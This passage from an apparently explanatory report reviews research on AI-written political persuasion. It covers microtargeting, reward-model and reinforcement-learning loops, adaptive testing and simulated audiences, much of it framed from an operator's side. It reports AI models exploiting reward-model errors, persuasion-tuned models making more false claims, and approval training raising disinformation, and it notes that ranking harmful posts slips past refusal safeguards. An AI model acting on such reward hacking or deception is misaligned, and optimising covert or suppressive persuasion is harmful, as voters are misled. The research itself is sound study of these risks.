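Much of the disagreement comes from researchers comparing tailored messages with different baselines. In the experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, correctly targeted messages did 1.7 points better than wrongly targeted ones but 1.4 points worse than untargeted ones. Neither difference was statistically significant, but they illustrate how changing the baseline can reverse the conclusion. Wrongly targeted messages are a weak baseline, and a campaign would rarely choose to send them.

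*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) reports that Salvi and colleagues found GPT-4 more persuasive than a human debater in roughly two-thirds of trials when it was given personal details about its opponent. This comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the personal details from whatever advantage GPT-4 would have had without them.

Meguellati and colleagues' own experiments have the same limitation. They had GPT-3.5 write one-line phone ads for people high in openness (an interest in new ideas) or neuroticism (a tendency to worry), and compared these with human-written ads for the same traits. Each of 400 people rated one ad. Readers high in openness rated the AI's openness ad 4.14 out of 5 on average, while other readers rated it 3.71. Readers high in neuroticism rated the AI's neuroticism ad 3.84, while other readers rated it 4.00, a difference that could easily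 be due to chance.

This doesn't show that the two groups need different ads, because people high in openness may like phone ads more in general. The experiment also had no generic ad for comparison. In a second experiment of 800 people, the researchers dropped personalisation and used newer models. Participants preferred the AI ads to human-made ones by 59.1% to 40.9%. AI can make good ads for a general audience, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to show whether generic ads beat personalised ones.

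Researchers also measure different outcomes. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found that people consistently rated political ads as more persuasive when the ads matched their personalities. Their simulation suggests that better matching would persuade an extra 2,490 people out of every 100,000. But the ratings were on a five-point scale, and the simulation counts anyone whose rating passes the midpoint as persuaded. Someone can rate an ad as persuasive without changing their mind about a policy or candidate.

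The type of personal data may matter too. The studies that found little or no benefit mostly used demographics and political views, while several of the positive ones used personality. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports three more studies in which personality-matched political ads kept their advantage even when a pop-up warned readers about the targeting. Personality could be a better guide to what persuades people than age or party. But the personality studies also tend to use different baselines and outcomes from the others, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference in results comes from the data.

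*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes research as still divided between studies that find gains from matching messages to personality or values and large studies that find little benefit over strong generic prompts. For changing political attitudes, current methods of AI tailoring probably add less than a point to the effect of a good generic message.

### What it costs to split a sample

A campaign that wants to know which message works best on each group also needs more respondents. The campaign in the earlier example tested five ads on 1,000 people each. If it splits those people into four equal groups, each ad has only 250 viewers per group, and the standard error doubles from 1.58 to 3.16 points. Reducing it to 1.58 in every group would take 4,000 people per ad.

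Whether the split is worthwhile depends on how closely the groups agree about the ads. Let r be the correlation between an ad's effects in any two groups, where 1 means that the groups agree perfectly and 0 means that their preferences are unrelated. If the spread of true effects within each group is s, the spread of the ads' average effects across all four groups is:

**s × √(r + (1 − r)/4)**

The table compares the two strategies by applying the selection-gain formula to these spreads. It uses the 2018 spread of 1.5 points within each group and shows the gains, in percentage points, over picking an ad at random.

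| Correlation between groups | Best single ad, 1,000 people per ad | Separate choice for each group, 1,000 people per ad | Best single ad, perfect test | Separate choice for each group, perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.75 | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| 0.8 | 1.06 | 0.75 | 1.61 | 1.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 1.38 | 1.74 |
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 1.74 |

When each ad is tested on 1,000 people, choosing an ad separately for each group is better only if the correlation is below about 0.4. With the smaller spread of the 2020 downballot races, the threshold falls to about a third. If the correlation is 0.8, targeting adds only 0.13 points even with a perfect test.

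A campaign would also struggle to confirm that two groups rank its ads differently. It would have to compare ad A's lead over ad B in one group with A's lead in the other, using four sets of 250 people, one for each ad in each group. The standard error of that comparison is 6.3 points, so the two leads would have to differ by nearly 13 points, or about two standard errors, to meet the usual threshold. Few campaign ads have effects large enough for that, so a different winner in each group will often be due to chance.

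Estimates quickly become less precise as the number of characteristics grows. Splitting 1,000 people by one yes-or-no characteristic leaves 500 in each group, with a standard error of 2.2 points. Splitting them by four creates 16 groups of about 62 people, with a standard error of 6.3 points. This may partly explain why Tappin and colleagues gained nothing by adding characteristics.

A campaign can choose better ads for each group if it starts from the overall ranking and departs from it only where a group's results are strongly different, rather than treating each group as a separate test. This keeps most of the gain from the single best ad when the groups agree, and still lets the campaign use a different ad for a group whose results differ greatly.

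When AI writes a unique message for every reader, each audience is a single person, so nobody can measure the effect of any one message. An operator can only test the tailoring method as a whole, by randomly giving some people tailored messages and others the best generic one. Covert networks that tailor posts to different audiences face the same problem.

### When targeting still pays

Targeting is most promising when a campaign has a large test, one obvious dividing line between audiences, and an issue on which the two sides care about different things. It also makes sense when an ad that wins over one group puts off another. The campaign should check any such difference on new people before relying on it, because the winner's curse applies within each group and is worse in small samples.

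The campaign also needs accurate information about its audience. In both of Caffier and colleagues' experiments, people rated AI posts tailored to the wrong person as less persuasive than generic AI posts, and correctly tailored ones as no more persuasive. By that measure, a campaign that guessed wrong about some of its readers would have done better not to tailor its posts, although the donation results in the second experiment were more favourable to tailoring.

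Choosing whom to reach can matter even when the messages rank in the same order for every group. A campaign that reminds people to vote wants to reach its own supporters, because a reminder that works equally well on everyone would also bring out its opponent's supporters if they received it. An operator who wants to discourage voting would target the other side's supporters.

Young Mie Kim and colleagues studied voter suppression ads in *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*. Among more than 10,000 Americans, those who saw such ads on Facebook were 1.9% less likely to vote than those who did not, according to On Wisconsin, a university alumni magazine. The two groups may have differed in other ways that affected whether they voted.

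Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023) give a more cautious estimate in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, which used random assignment to study an $8.9 million programme of ads against Donald Trump that ran for eight months in five battleground states in 2020. They concluded that even large digital campaigns in presidential elections are likely to cause only modest differences in turnout between groups.

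Campaigns also rarely learn whether their targeting worked, because they can't see how individuals vote. David Rand, one of Tappin's co-authors, told MIT News that a company selling products online can see who buys them and keep improving its targeting.

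## How does AI write messages and improve them from feedback?

Political persuaders can use AI to run a feedback loop like the one that online sellers use. A language model writes several variants of a message, and the operator shows them to people and records the responses. The operator can then use the results to train a second model that picks out promising drafts, to retrain the first model, or to show the leading variant to more people. Most published systems of this kind aim for clicks. Studies that measured people's opinions found that training and prompting can also make AI more persuasive, though often somewhat less accurate.

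### One round of the loop

Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026), in *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, describe a system that Meta has used on real ads. One round works like this:

1. A person writes a starting ad, and a language model writes five variants of it.
2. A ranking model, which Meta trained on the results of earlier A/B tests, puts the five in order.
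3. The language model receives the ordered list and writes five more variants that are meant to beat the leader.
4. The ranking model orders all ten. The system repeats these steps several times in parallel and passes the top variant from each run to human reviewers.
5. The variants that the reviewers approve go into an adaptive test on real users, whose responses determine the winner.

The main experiment compared 40 AI-refined ads with 10 human-written ones. The top six were all AI-refined, and the best of them got 45.1% more engagement than the best human-written ad. In two further experiments, the best AI ad beat the best human-written ad by 46.7% and 36.2%.

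Some of this advantage comes from there being four times as many AI ads as human ads. If the two kinds had been equally good, the top six would still all have been AI ads about 24% of the time. An operator may not care, since cheap variants are a major reason to use AI, but the result doesn't show that a typical AI ad was better than a typical human one.

This system improves the language model's instructions without changing the model. *TextBO* (2025) similarly treats improving an ad as a search for a better prompt.

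### Predicting which drafts will do well

The ranking model in this system is a reward model, which predicts from past results how well a new message will do. Developers often train reward models on pairs of messages from the same test, because click rates in different tests also depend on the audience, the season and the product. The model gives each message a score, r, and training adjusts the scores until this formula fits the past results as well as possible:

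**probability that A beats B = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))**

Equal scores give each message a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of one point gives A a 73% chance.

A reward model can score thousands of drafts at almost no cost, while a test on people has room for only a few. How much this helps depends on how good the predictions are. In the selection-gain formula for a test on people, s/√(s² + e²) is the correlation between the ads' scores and their true effects. A reward model has its own correlation, c, so choosing the draft with the highest predicted score gives:

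**gain over a random draft = c × s × m**

As before, s is the spread of the drafts' true effects. The multiplier m is 1.63 for 12 drafts and 2.51 for 100.

The correlation between scores and results can be quite low. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model trained on about 7 million pairs of Facebook ads. On new pairs, the model picked the ad with more clicks about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. If scores and results follow normal curves, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. Choosing the best-scoring of 12 drafts would then improve results by an average of 0.36 standard deviations, compared with 1.63 for a perfect predictor.

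The 57% figure probably understates the model's ability to pick the better ad, because the results it had to predict also contain chance error. Some ads had only 2,000 views. At a click rate of 3%, the standard error for such an ad is about 0.4 percentage points, so the worse ad in a pair will often get more clicks.

Even a correlation of 0.22 can be useful. In a race like the 2020 presidential election, surveying 1,000 people per ad would cost $2,500 an ad, and the results would have a correlation of only about 0.19 with the ads' true effects. But the survey measures vote choice, and a model that predicts clicks this well may not help a campaign predict votes at all.

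In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the ad that the ranking model placed first finished 43rd out of 50. The model's top 30 included five of the six ads that beat the best human-written ad, but 30 ads chosen at random would include at least five of them about 22% of the time. This comparison slightly understates the model's ability, because it had already filtered out the drafts it scored as weak. Lee and colleagues conclude that a reward model is good enough to suggest which ads to test, but not to choose the winner.

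### Training the writer on clicks

A developer can also use the results to change the model that writes the messages. Jiang and colleagues did this with AdLlama, a version of Meta's Llama 2 that suggests rewordings of an advertiser's text. Facebook advertisers had long been testing several texts with the same picture and the same audience, so Meta had records of which wording got more clicks. The researchers trained their reward model on these records, then used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and training makes its high-scoring attempts more likely. AdLlama wrote ads, the reward model scored them, and the training maximised:

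**predicted score − β × (drift from the original model) − α × (length of the ad)**

The numbers β and α set how heavily training penalises drift and length. Without the length penalty, AdLlama tended to write longer and longer ads.

Even with both penalties, the scores kept rising after the ads had started to become repetitive or irrelevant. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to overoptimisation, meaning that the AI writer had begun to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The winner's curse has a similar cause, because a harder search for high scores finds more messages that scored well through error. To address overoptimisation, they used a small set of human ratings and a second reward model, trained on different data, to choose an earlier version of AdLlama.

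A ten-week live test followed, from February to April 2024, in which 34,849 American advertisers had either AdLlama or an older model that imitated a set of curated ads. AdLlama raised the click rate by 6.7%, from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%. Even with 640,000 ad variations, the size of the gain is uncertain, with a 95% interval from under 1% to about 13%.

The test compared AdLlama with another AI model, not with human writers. Advertisers who had AdLlama created 18.5% more ad variations. Facebook's delivery system favours the variations that perform best, so part of the increase in clicks may have come from the extra variations. All the researchers were current or former Meta employees.

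AdLlama also went through only one round of feedback, which came from the results of human-written ads. The researchers suggest training it on the results of its own ads as a next step, but they didn't do so. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can learn from a huge archive of past tests, but not that the gains accumulate over repeated rounds.

### Sending more people to the better message

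An adaptive test changes which messages people see without changing the writer. Lee and colleagues used Thompson sampling, which shows each message in proportion to the probability that it is the best. The method is named after William R. Thompson. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) cites his 1933 paper on the likelihood that one unknown probability exceeds another.

Suppose an operator shows two messages to 100 people each. The first gets 10 clicks and the second gets 14. The operator starts by treating every click rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, as *Online Evaluation of Audiences for Targeted Advertising via Bandit Experiments* (2019) does. After the test, a beta distribution describes which click rates are plausible for each message. Its two parameters are the number of clicks plus one and the number of people who didn't click plus one:

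- First message: Beta(11, 91), with a mean of 10.8% and a standard deviation of 3.1 points.
- Second message: Beta(15, 87), with a mean of 14.7% and a standard deviation of 3.5 points.

The means differ by 3.9 points, and the standard deviation of that difference is √(3.1² + 3.5²), or about 4.6 points. The second message therefore has about an 80% chance of being better.

For each new person, the system draws a random click rate from each distribution and shows the message with the higher draw. About 80 of the next 100 people will see the second message and 20 the first. The system then updates both distributions and repeats. If the second message was ahead only by luck, the first still gets enough views to catch up.

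The evidence behind the 80% probability is weak. More than 40% of the time, two equally good messages with a click rate of 12% would differ by at least four clicks. The data are compatible with the second message being anywhere from 5 points worse to 13 points better.

The starting assumption also overstates the leading message's chance of being better, because it treats a click rate of 90% as no less likely than one of 10%. If the operator knows from experience that its messages have true click rates averaging 12%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the probability that the second message is better falls to about 60%. With ten times as many views and the same observed click rates, the original calculation would give a probability above 99%.

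Adaptive tests can also help with personalised messages, each of which normally reaches too few people to test. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) describes a system that encourages people to exercise. An adaptive algorithm chooses among four types of message based on facts about the person, such as how confident they are that they can exercise, and a language model writes the text. The algorithm only has to learn which of the four types works for whom, so it can combine results from many people who saw different wording.

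### Changing minds instead of winning clicks

These methods improve whatever outcome the operator measures. For example, a reward model trained on Donati and Song's Facebook figures would have scored the post with opposing comments higher, even though such comments made people less supportive.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* applied some of the same methods to opinions. Between December 2024 and May 2025, a team led by Kobi Hackenburg and Ben Tappin ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, covering 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, talked to a model that argued for the position, and then rated it again. The conversations averaged about seven turns and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

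Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and the difference for GPT-4.5 was 52%. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. Argyle and colleagues had found no clear advantage for conversation, but their experiments were far smaller.

The researchers then measured how much different changes to the model added to its persuasive effect.

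| Change | Added effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.6 |
| Reward model choosing each reply, open models | 2.3 |
| Reward model choosing each reply, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Training on successful past conversations, open models | 0.3 (not statistically significant) |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 |

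The team trained the reward model, a version of GPT-4o, on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment to predict how much each reply would change the person's mind. In the later experiments, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger and more expensive model. An operator without access to the best models could therefore make up much of the difference if it had enough data on past conversations.

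Commercial models gained less. The researchers suggest this is because these models' drafts are more alike, which gives the reward model less variation to choose from (a smaller s in the formula above). All the drafts for a given reply also came from the same prompt, so a system that compared drafts from different prompts might gain more.

Training the model on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations barely made it more persuasive. Some of those conversations may have scored well because the participant was easy to persuade, so the model may have learned to copy a style that had little to do with the result.

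In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 people read texts on ten political issues, most of them written by versions of a small Llama model. Training the model on persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 73%. Further training on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments produced no measurable further increase.

But the comparison model had previously been trained on conspiracy websites, which makes it a weak baseline. GPT-4 also did no better than a neutral text, which is surprising given how persuasive other studies have found it. The earlier, much larger study is better evidence of what training on past successes adds to an ordinary chatbot.

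Prompting mattered about as much as the reward model. A model told only to be as persuasive as it could moved opinions by an average of 8.3 points. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6. Prompts to appeal to the person's moral values or to draw out their views before arguing, both techniques from research on human persuasion, did worse than the basic prompt.

Across the eight prompting strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable differences between all the study's conditions.

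Developers' choices after the initial training can have an even larger effect. Two versions of GPT-4o, released about seven months apart, moved opinions by 8.6 and 11.8 points, a larger difference than the researchers would expect from ten times as much computing power. The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training moved opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed.

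### Frontier models against real campaign ads

These figures don't show whether AI is more persuasive than what campaigns already do. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) made that comparison in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, using two survey experiments with 19,145 people and seven models. They measured the change in the share of people who agreed with the persuader's position.

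A human advocate's 30-to-60-second video moved 13.5% of people on whether illegal immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition, and a conversation with AI moved 20.3%. The AI conversations moved 13.6% on the minimum wage, compared with an estimated 5.9% for an ad. A technical fault had replaced that ad with a blank page, so the researchers adjusted an estimate from an earlier experiment to account for differences between the two samples.

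The second experiment, in November 2025, compared four models and tested the fact-based prompt that had worked best in the earlier British study. The table shows the effects in percentage points.

| Model | Overall | Plain prompt | Fact-based prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

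The models ranked in the same order on both issues, although the overall estimates have standard errors of 3 to 5 points. The fact-based prompt had no overall advantage. It made OpenAI's models clearly less persuasive in both experiments, while its effects on the others were smaller and less certain. An operator who finds a good prompt for one model would therefore need to retest it after switching to another.

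Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, was associated with the largest changes in opinion. Rebutting the participant was associated with smaller changes, and citing sources and numbers had no detectable association. The strategies were not randomly assigned, so cause and effect may partly run the other way. For example, a chatbot may be more likely to suggest calling a representative once the person already seems to agree.

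The comparison with ads is also partly a comparison of formats. The chatbot typically wrote more than 600 words per conversation and could answer objections, while an ad lasted a minute at most. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) removes this difference by having people and AI argue in the same kind of text chat. Randomly chosen laypeople, who were offered cash bonuses for doing well, moved opinions by 4.7 points, and AI moved them by 8.2 points more than the laypeople did. AI was also more persuasive than expert human persuaders.

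### What happens to accuracy

In the *Levers* experiments, the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A version of GPT-4o with web search checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them as accurate. On a sample of messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o used the fact-based prompt, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. Choosing replies with a reward model reduced accuracy by 2.2 points in the open models. Training on successful past conversations raised it by 4.9 points but added almost no persuasion. In the most persuasive conditions, the models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16% across the study. That is roughly six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation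 instead of one.

The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. In one condition, researchers told a large Llama model to use made-up information, and it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more false ones were no more persuasive either. It seems more likely that models make false claims because they run out of accurate ones when pushed to produce many facts. If so, a developer could probably remove many of the errors without making the model much less persuasive, though the study didn't test this.

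Training on an audience's approval can reduce accuracy even when nobody asks for more facts. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) instructed two small open models to stay truthful while writing sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Another language model, answering as 20 different people, chose between pairs of messages, and the researchers trained the two models on the winners.

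Simulated voters preferred the trained models' campaign statements to the untrained models' in 52% to 55% of comparisons. Training also increased the share of statements that contained disinformation, from 5.7% to about 7% for one model and from 5.1% to 6.4% for the other. The share with populist rhetoric rose from 27% to 30% for one model and from 23% to about 25% for the other. Among social media posts, the share with disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for one model but fell for the other.

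The abstract reports a 4.9% gain in vote share alongside a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the two figures come from different models. The 22.3% is a relative increase, equal to 1.3 percentage points.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. Disinformation in campaign statements did not rise on average, but populist rhetoric still rose, by 19%. Training for approval therefore seems to change a model's tone fairly reliably, while its effect on truthfulness depends on who judges the messages.

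The researchers tested only the sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained model's version 56% of the time. Real voters might punish false claims that a simulated audience can't check. But simulated feedback is so cheap that developers are likely to use more of it. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) reward a model at every turn of a conversation based on changes in a simulated listener's beliefs.

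### When nobody has agreed to be persuaded

Nearly all these results on opinions come from paid participants who gave the AI their attention. People may also change their stated opinion without acting on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects of AI conversations on political behaviour, but notes in its introduction that effects on attitudes and on behaviour don't always match in other fields. A reward model trained on survey answers could therefore miss the messages that get people to act.

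Velez and colleagues measured the effect of persuasion during everyday use of an AI assistant. They built an assistant and recruited American voters to use it. After a four-week introduction, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions for eight weeks. One group's assistant argued against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used an ordinary assistant and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

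Eight weeks of occasional arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question, the estimated shifts are 1 percentage point for the occasional arguments, which is not distinguishable from zero, and 21 points for the conversation.

One problem was that basic income rarely came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the assistant, 40% of the persuasion group never saw it mentioned. If the assistant had no effect on those people, it moved the others by about 0.06 standard deviations, still only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark is apparently much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

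Such small effects would also make it hard for an operator to learn which approach works better. Suppose one way of slipping arguments into everyday conversations is 50% more persuasive than another. Based on this experiment's precision, an operator would need roughly 11,000 people per version, each using the assistant for eight weeks, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For openly persuasive conversations, about 120 people per version would be enough.

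## Can simulated audiences replace tests on people?

An operator that can't afford to survey thousands of people could have a language model answer in their place, creating a simulated audience, also called a synthetic or silicon sample. This costs very little, gives quick answers, and leaves nothing for a social media platform to see. The company hosting the model could see the prompts, unless the operator downloaded an open-weight model and ran it on its own computers. If simulated tests worked well, an operator could do most of its learning in private and would need few real attempts before the main use of a message, when the stakes are high.

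Simulated audiences are popular. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, mentions several hot start-ups and hundreds of research papers, but is confused about why anyone thinks the method is a good idea. For some purposes, the evidence is more favourable than Recht's view suggests. Language models predict fairly well which treatments in a survey experiment have large effects. They seem to be worse at ranking treatments that have the same aim, and worse still at predicting how groups differ.

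### How a simulated test works

The basic method has three steps:

1. The tester writes profiles of people, such as a 52-year-old nurse in Ohio who leans Republican, in roughly the proportions found in the population.
2. For each profile, the model reads a message or a control text and answers a survey question as that person would.
3. The tester averages the answers for each message and subtracts the control average.

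In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) turned each human observation from a well-known survey experiment on judging accuracy into a prompt, so that models' answers could be compared directly with people's. The models, which had no special training, answered each prompt with one number from 0 to 10.

A simulated sample can be as large as the tester likes, but size doesn't help as much as it does with people. On a yes-or-no question, 100,000 real respondents give a standard error of about 0.16 percentage points, and a large enough survey will eventually find the message that does best among the people surveyed. A simulated sample of the same size could show an equally small standard error, but it would only measure how much the model's answers vary. If the model is wrong about how people react to an argument, all the simulated respondents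 share the mistake, and adding more won't correct it.

A simulated test is therefore better understood as a forecast of a survey's result than as a cheap survey. Recht is sceptical of the method but sees nothing wrong with using models to forecast.

### Predicting the results of real experiments

The best-known comparison of simulated and real responses is *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants, and had GPT-4 simulate the responses. Its predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, at least as high as the correlation for human forecasters. The correlation stayed high for experiments that weren't public before GPT-4's training cutoff, so the model wasn't just repeating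 published results.

The economist Steve Bickley, writing about the later version of the study in *Nature*, points out that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. Doubling every effect leaves the ranking of messages unchanged, so the error wouldn't matter much to an operator choosing between them, but it would matter to one deciding whether a campaign is worth its cost.

A correlation of 0.85 across many experiments is also weaker evidence of an ability to rank similar messages than it appears. Suppose the average effect differs between experiments with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the messages within each experiment differ with a standard deviation of 1 point. A forecaster who knew every experiment's average but gave all its messages the same score would achieve a correlation of 3/√(3² + 1²), or 0.95, without being able to rank the messages within any experiment.

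Megastudies, such as the 63-country climate study with 11 interventions, are closer to what an operator needs because they test many treatments with the same aim on the same outcome. In a second archive of 15 megastudies with 606 effects, GPT-4's correlations were lower, though comparable to those of expert forecasters. Matching experts may not mean much for political messages, since political practitioners did barely better than chance at predicting which ones persuade. Bickley notes that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

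Results are also mixed for research other than surveys. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes a study in which GPT-4 chose the right outcome for about 78% of published field experiments in economics and social science. It did worse on experiments that were about gender or took place outside the West.

### How accurate would a simulation have to be?

A simulated audience could be useful to an operator with a correlation well below 0.85. By the selection-gain formula, results from testing each ad on 1,000 people correlate with the ads' true effects at about 0.69 in the 2018 races, 0.30 in the 2020 downballot races and 0.19 in the 2020 presidential race. A simulated audience that matched these correlations when ranking ads *within* a race would be as useful as the survey, at a tiny fraction of the price.

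Like a reward model, a simulated audience could be useful even if its scores correlate only weakly with the true effects of ads, because it can score far more drafts than a survey can. In the 2020 downballot races, if that correlation were only 0.14, using a simulated audience to pick the best of 100 drafts would gain as much as picking the best of five ads by surveying 1,000 people about each. This assumes that AI-written drafts differ as much as real campaign ads did, and they may be more alike.

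The case for simulated testing therefore depends on whether it is at least modestly accurate when comparing closely matched messages. The average correlation across unrelated experiments can't show this, and an operator can check it only with real results for a good number of its own messages.

Some evidence suggests that close comparisons between messages are difficult to simulate. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research. This significantly reduced the agreement between people's ratings and the models', by an amount that varied between models. The study measured moral judgement rather than persuasion, but the variants in a message test often differ by similarly small changes in wording. A model trained on a lot of text about fairness and the minimum wage may be able to predict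 how people generally react to an argument linking the two, but not which of two phrasings works better.

Training models on individual responses from past experiments can improve simulations, as Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*. An operator could do the same with a large archive of its own tests, much as Meta trained its reward model on past ads, but it would first have to run those tests on people.

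Simulated audiences could also help someone who wants to do harm. According to Bickley, researchers tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. A model that refuses to write such posts may still rank existing ones, so a safeguard that only blocks writing them would not prevent this use.

### Where simulated groups go wrong

A simulation used for microtargeting must predict how a message's effect differs between groups (an interaction), which is harder than predicting its average effect (a main effect). *The AI interviewer* reports that when Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4, the model reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions.

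*How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith et al., Pew Research Center, 2026) found that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and to give some answers almost unanimously. If the same happens with reactions to messages, an operator who relied on simulated tests would tailor messages too much, using a set of stereotyped messages instead of the single best one.

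Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* shows that simulated samples can be accurate overall but have large errors within subgroups. In the company's first tests, they came within 4 percentage points of the human result on frequently asked political questions. Within subgroups, the average error was 10 points, and it could reach 30 in the smallest. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Some of the error must also come from sampling error in the human survey, since a subgroup of 50 people has a standard error of about 7 points, but that can't plausibly explain a 30-point gap.

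A more ambitious approach is to build a "digital twin" of each respondent from their earlier answers. In *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, Gupta (2026) reports on a study that found twins don't yet replicate the views of the people they are modelled on. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) identifies five systematic distortions using preregistered comparisons.

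Giving the model more information doesn't reliably fix this. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Verasight added voter records, respondents' other attitudes and step-by-step reasoning, and switched to a better model. Accuracy did not consistently improve, and predictions of Donald Trump's approval rating got worse. Much of the other evidence here comes from GPT-4, an older model, but these results are a reason not to assume newer models have solved the problem.

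### Adding simulated answers to real ones

Many researchers justify using a model in place of people in a new setting by showing that it matched people in a related one. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) calls this "validate-then-simulate" and describes it as a heuristic. The match may not carry over to the new setting, and researchers wouldn't know unless they tested people there too.

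The alternative is to survey some people and use simulated answers to make the result more precise. In its simplest form, the estimate for each message is:

**average simulated answer + average of (real answer − simulated answer) among the people surveyed**

The second term corrects the model's average error. If the model overestimates a message's performance by 5 points, the term uses the real respondents' answers to lower the estimate by 5 points, apart from chance error. *Validating language models as study participants* explains that such calibration keeps the results valid under explicit assumptions, and that the validate-then-simulate approach does not.

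How much precision the simulated answers add depends on ρ, the correlation between each person's answer and the simulated answer for that person. With a very large simulated sample and the best weighting, surveying n people is as precise as surveying n/(1 − ρ²) people without simulation. Surveying 1,000 people would be as precise as surveying about 1,333 if the correlation were 0.5, but only about 1,042 if it were 0.2. The weak correlation between digital twins' answers and real people's answers therefore limits this method too. Background questions about the respondents already provide some of the same gain in precision.

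van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, compare several more sophisticated versions of the method and offer software for dividing a budget between people and predictions. For an operator, this means a somewhat cheaper survey, but still a survey. The larger saving probably comes from using simulation earlier, to discard weak drafts before testing the rest on people.

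### Training a persuader on simulated listeners

Simulated audiences can also provide the feedback for training a model to persuade. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had a small Llama model argue for a claim to a larger Llama model, which played the listener and gave its position from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). They trained the small model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for moving the listener towards its side.

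They then tested the trained persuader on two listener models it had not encountered before. The table shows the average movement after three rounds of argument. The last column shows the results for DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, without this training.

| Simulated listener | Small model before training | Small model after training | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (used in training) | 0.21 | 0.38 | 1.27 |
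| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.86 | 1.06 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.34 | 1.67 | 1.81 |

The improvement carried over to the other listeners, which suggests that the persuader hadn't just learned one model's quirks. Liu and colleagues also report that their persuader works on simulated listeners it wasn't trained on.

But the choice of listener mattered more than the training. The untrained small model moved Mistral further than DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama. With a single message instead of three rounds, DeepSeek-R1 moved Mistral by 1.48 points and Llama by 0.23. We can't tell from these results which listener is more like a person. Language models also learn from much of the same text, so a trick that works on three of them may still fail on people.

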